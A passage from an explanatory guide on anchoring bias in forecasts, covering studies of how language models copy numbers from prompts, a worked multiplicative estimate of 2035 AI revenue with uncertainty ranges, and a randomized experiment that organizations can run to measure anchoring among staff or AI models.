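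- **Playing a rational investor.** Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, found that this instruction made answers modestly more rational across a range of biases. Their models dated from 2024 or earlier.

When Jhang replaced the usual 0-to-100 scale with shorter ones, models copied numbers from the prompt much less often, but their probability estimates became less accurate.

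None of these studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026, and models from different developers vary too much to assume that a new model will behave like an older one. Leaving the headline number out of the prompt is safer than including it with a warning, but the figure may still be in the model's training data or turn up in a web search. Asking one model ten times doesn't produce ten independent estimates, and estimates from different companies' models aren't fully independent either, because the models were trained on much of the same text.

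### A worked estimate of AI revenue in 2035

The following example combines several of these methods. All the inputs are illustrative and none is a forecast.

The first step is to define the quantity to be estimated, which here is worldwide revenue in calendar year 2035, in 2026 dollars, from AI that does knowledge work. The estimate counts only what final customers pay, which avoids double-counting a developer's payments to a data center. It excludes advertising, chips and robots.

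Next, the estimator writes down a first guess, say $2 trillion, before looking anything up, so that later changes are visible. The guess may already be anchored, because anyone who has read this far has seen the $30 trillion figure many times.

The estimator then multiplies four numbers. World labor income is about $60 trillion a year. If 40 percent of this pays for knowledge work, AI does 30 percent of that work, and AI sellers charge 15 percent of the wages it would have cost, the revenue is:

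$60 trillion × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.15 = $1.08 trillion

The table also shows a low and a high case.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| World labor income | $60 trillion | $60 trillion | $60 trillion |
| Share paid for knowledge work | 30% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of that work done by AI | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| Price of AI as a share of the wage | 5% | 15% | 30% |
| Yearly AI revenue | $0.09 trillion | $1.08 trillion | $7.6 trillion |

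The high case is 84 times the low one, but this ratio overstates the uncertainty. Suppose the estimator gives each percentage a one-in-ten chance of being below its low value and a one-in-ten chance of being above its high value. If the three percentages are independent, the chance that all of them are above their high values is one in a thousand. Usually, a high value for one is partly offset by a middling or low value for another.

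A better range comes from measuring each input's distance from its central value on a logarithmic scale, squaring the distances, adding them, and taking the square root. This gives a range of roughly $0.2 trillion to $3.5 trillion, with an 80 percent chance of containing the answer. The range would be wider if the inputs tend to rise together, for example because more capable AI does more work and sells at a higher price. It would be narrower if competition pushes the price down as AI spreads.

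Multiplying parts doesn't remove anchoring, because each part can have its own anchor. The 30 percent might come from a half-remembered bank estimate of how much work AI can do, and the 15 percent may just be a round number that felt cautious. Small shifts also compound. If excitement about AI raises each of the three percentages by a quarter of its value, the result almost doubles. One precaution is to have different people estimate the inputs without knowing each other's answers or what the total is for. Whoever does the calculation should also state what it holds fixed. If world labor income grew by 2.5 percent a year until 2035, every result would be about a quarter higher.

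The estimator compares the result with the $30 trillion claim only after completing the estimate. Since $30 trillion is half of world labor income, the three percentages would have to multiply to 50 percent. If 40 percent of income goes to knowledge work, revenue would reach only $24 trillion even if AI did all of that work and cost as much as the people it replaced. If the share were 60 percent, as in the high case, revenue would reach $30 trillion if AI did all of the work at 83 percent of the wage.

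The claim therefore puts both the share of work done by AI and its price close to 100 percent. This is consistent with a total addressable market, but as a forecast it would mean that employers replaced nearly all their office workers and saved very little money. The formula leaves out work that nobody pays for today, so someone who expects cheap AI to create a lot of new demand should estimate that demand on a separate line instead of raising the total by feel.

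The estimator still has to reconcile $1.08 trillion with the first guess of $2 trillion. The guess would be right if AI did 56 percent of knowledge work instead of 30 percent, or if its price were 28 percent of the wage instead of 15 percent. If there is good evidence for either, the estimate should go up. An estimator who changes the estimate after reading the $30 trillion claim should likewise be able to name the input that changed and the evidence for changing it. Reverse valuation can provide a separate check, since it starts from share prices rather than wages.

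### A check that an organization can run

An organization can run a short experiment to measure how much headline numbers affect its own staff. Using the standard two-step procedure, it randomly assigns staff to see $300 billion, $30 trillion or no figure. Everyone then estimates yearly AI revenue in 2035, using the same definition of revenue and an empty answer box. Those who see a figure are also told, truthfully, that a computer chose it at random from a list. Staff answer alone and learn the purpose afterward.

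The ratio between the groups' medians shows how strongly the anchors affected the estimates. If the median is $700 billion after the low figure and $2.1 trillion after the high one, the estimates differ threefold, while the anchors differ a hundredfold. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, those differences are 0.48 and 2, so the anchoring index is 0.48 divided by 2, or 0.24. The group that saw no figure provides the baseline, though an imperfect one if its members already know the $30 trillion claim.

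Small organizations will detect only large effects. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 0.6 tenfold steps, a test with 30 people per group has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if one group's typical estimate is about 2.7 times the other's. With 100 people per group, a ratio of about 1.7 is enough. The test can't be used to rank employees, because Röseler and colleagues found that individual scores for susceptibility to anchoring are unreliable.

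The organization can use the same design to test a remedy by asking half of each group to estimate the three percentages before giving a total. It would keep that step if it narrows the gap. The organization can also run the experiment on an AI model, with a new conversation for each answer, before relying on the model for estimates.

To find out whether real headline numbers mislead or inform its staff, the organization needs to ask them a question whose answer it can soon check, such as what an AI company's revenue will be next quarter. It could show a random half of the staff a published forecast and its source, then see a few months later which half's estimates were closer.
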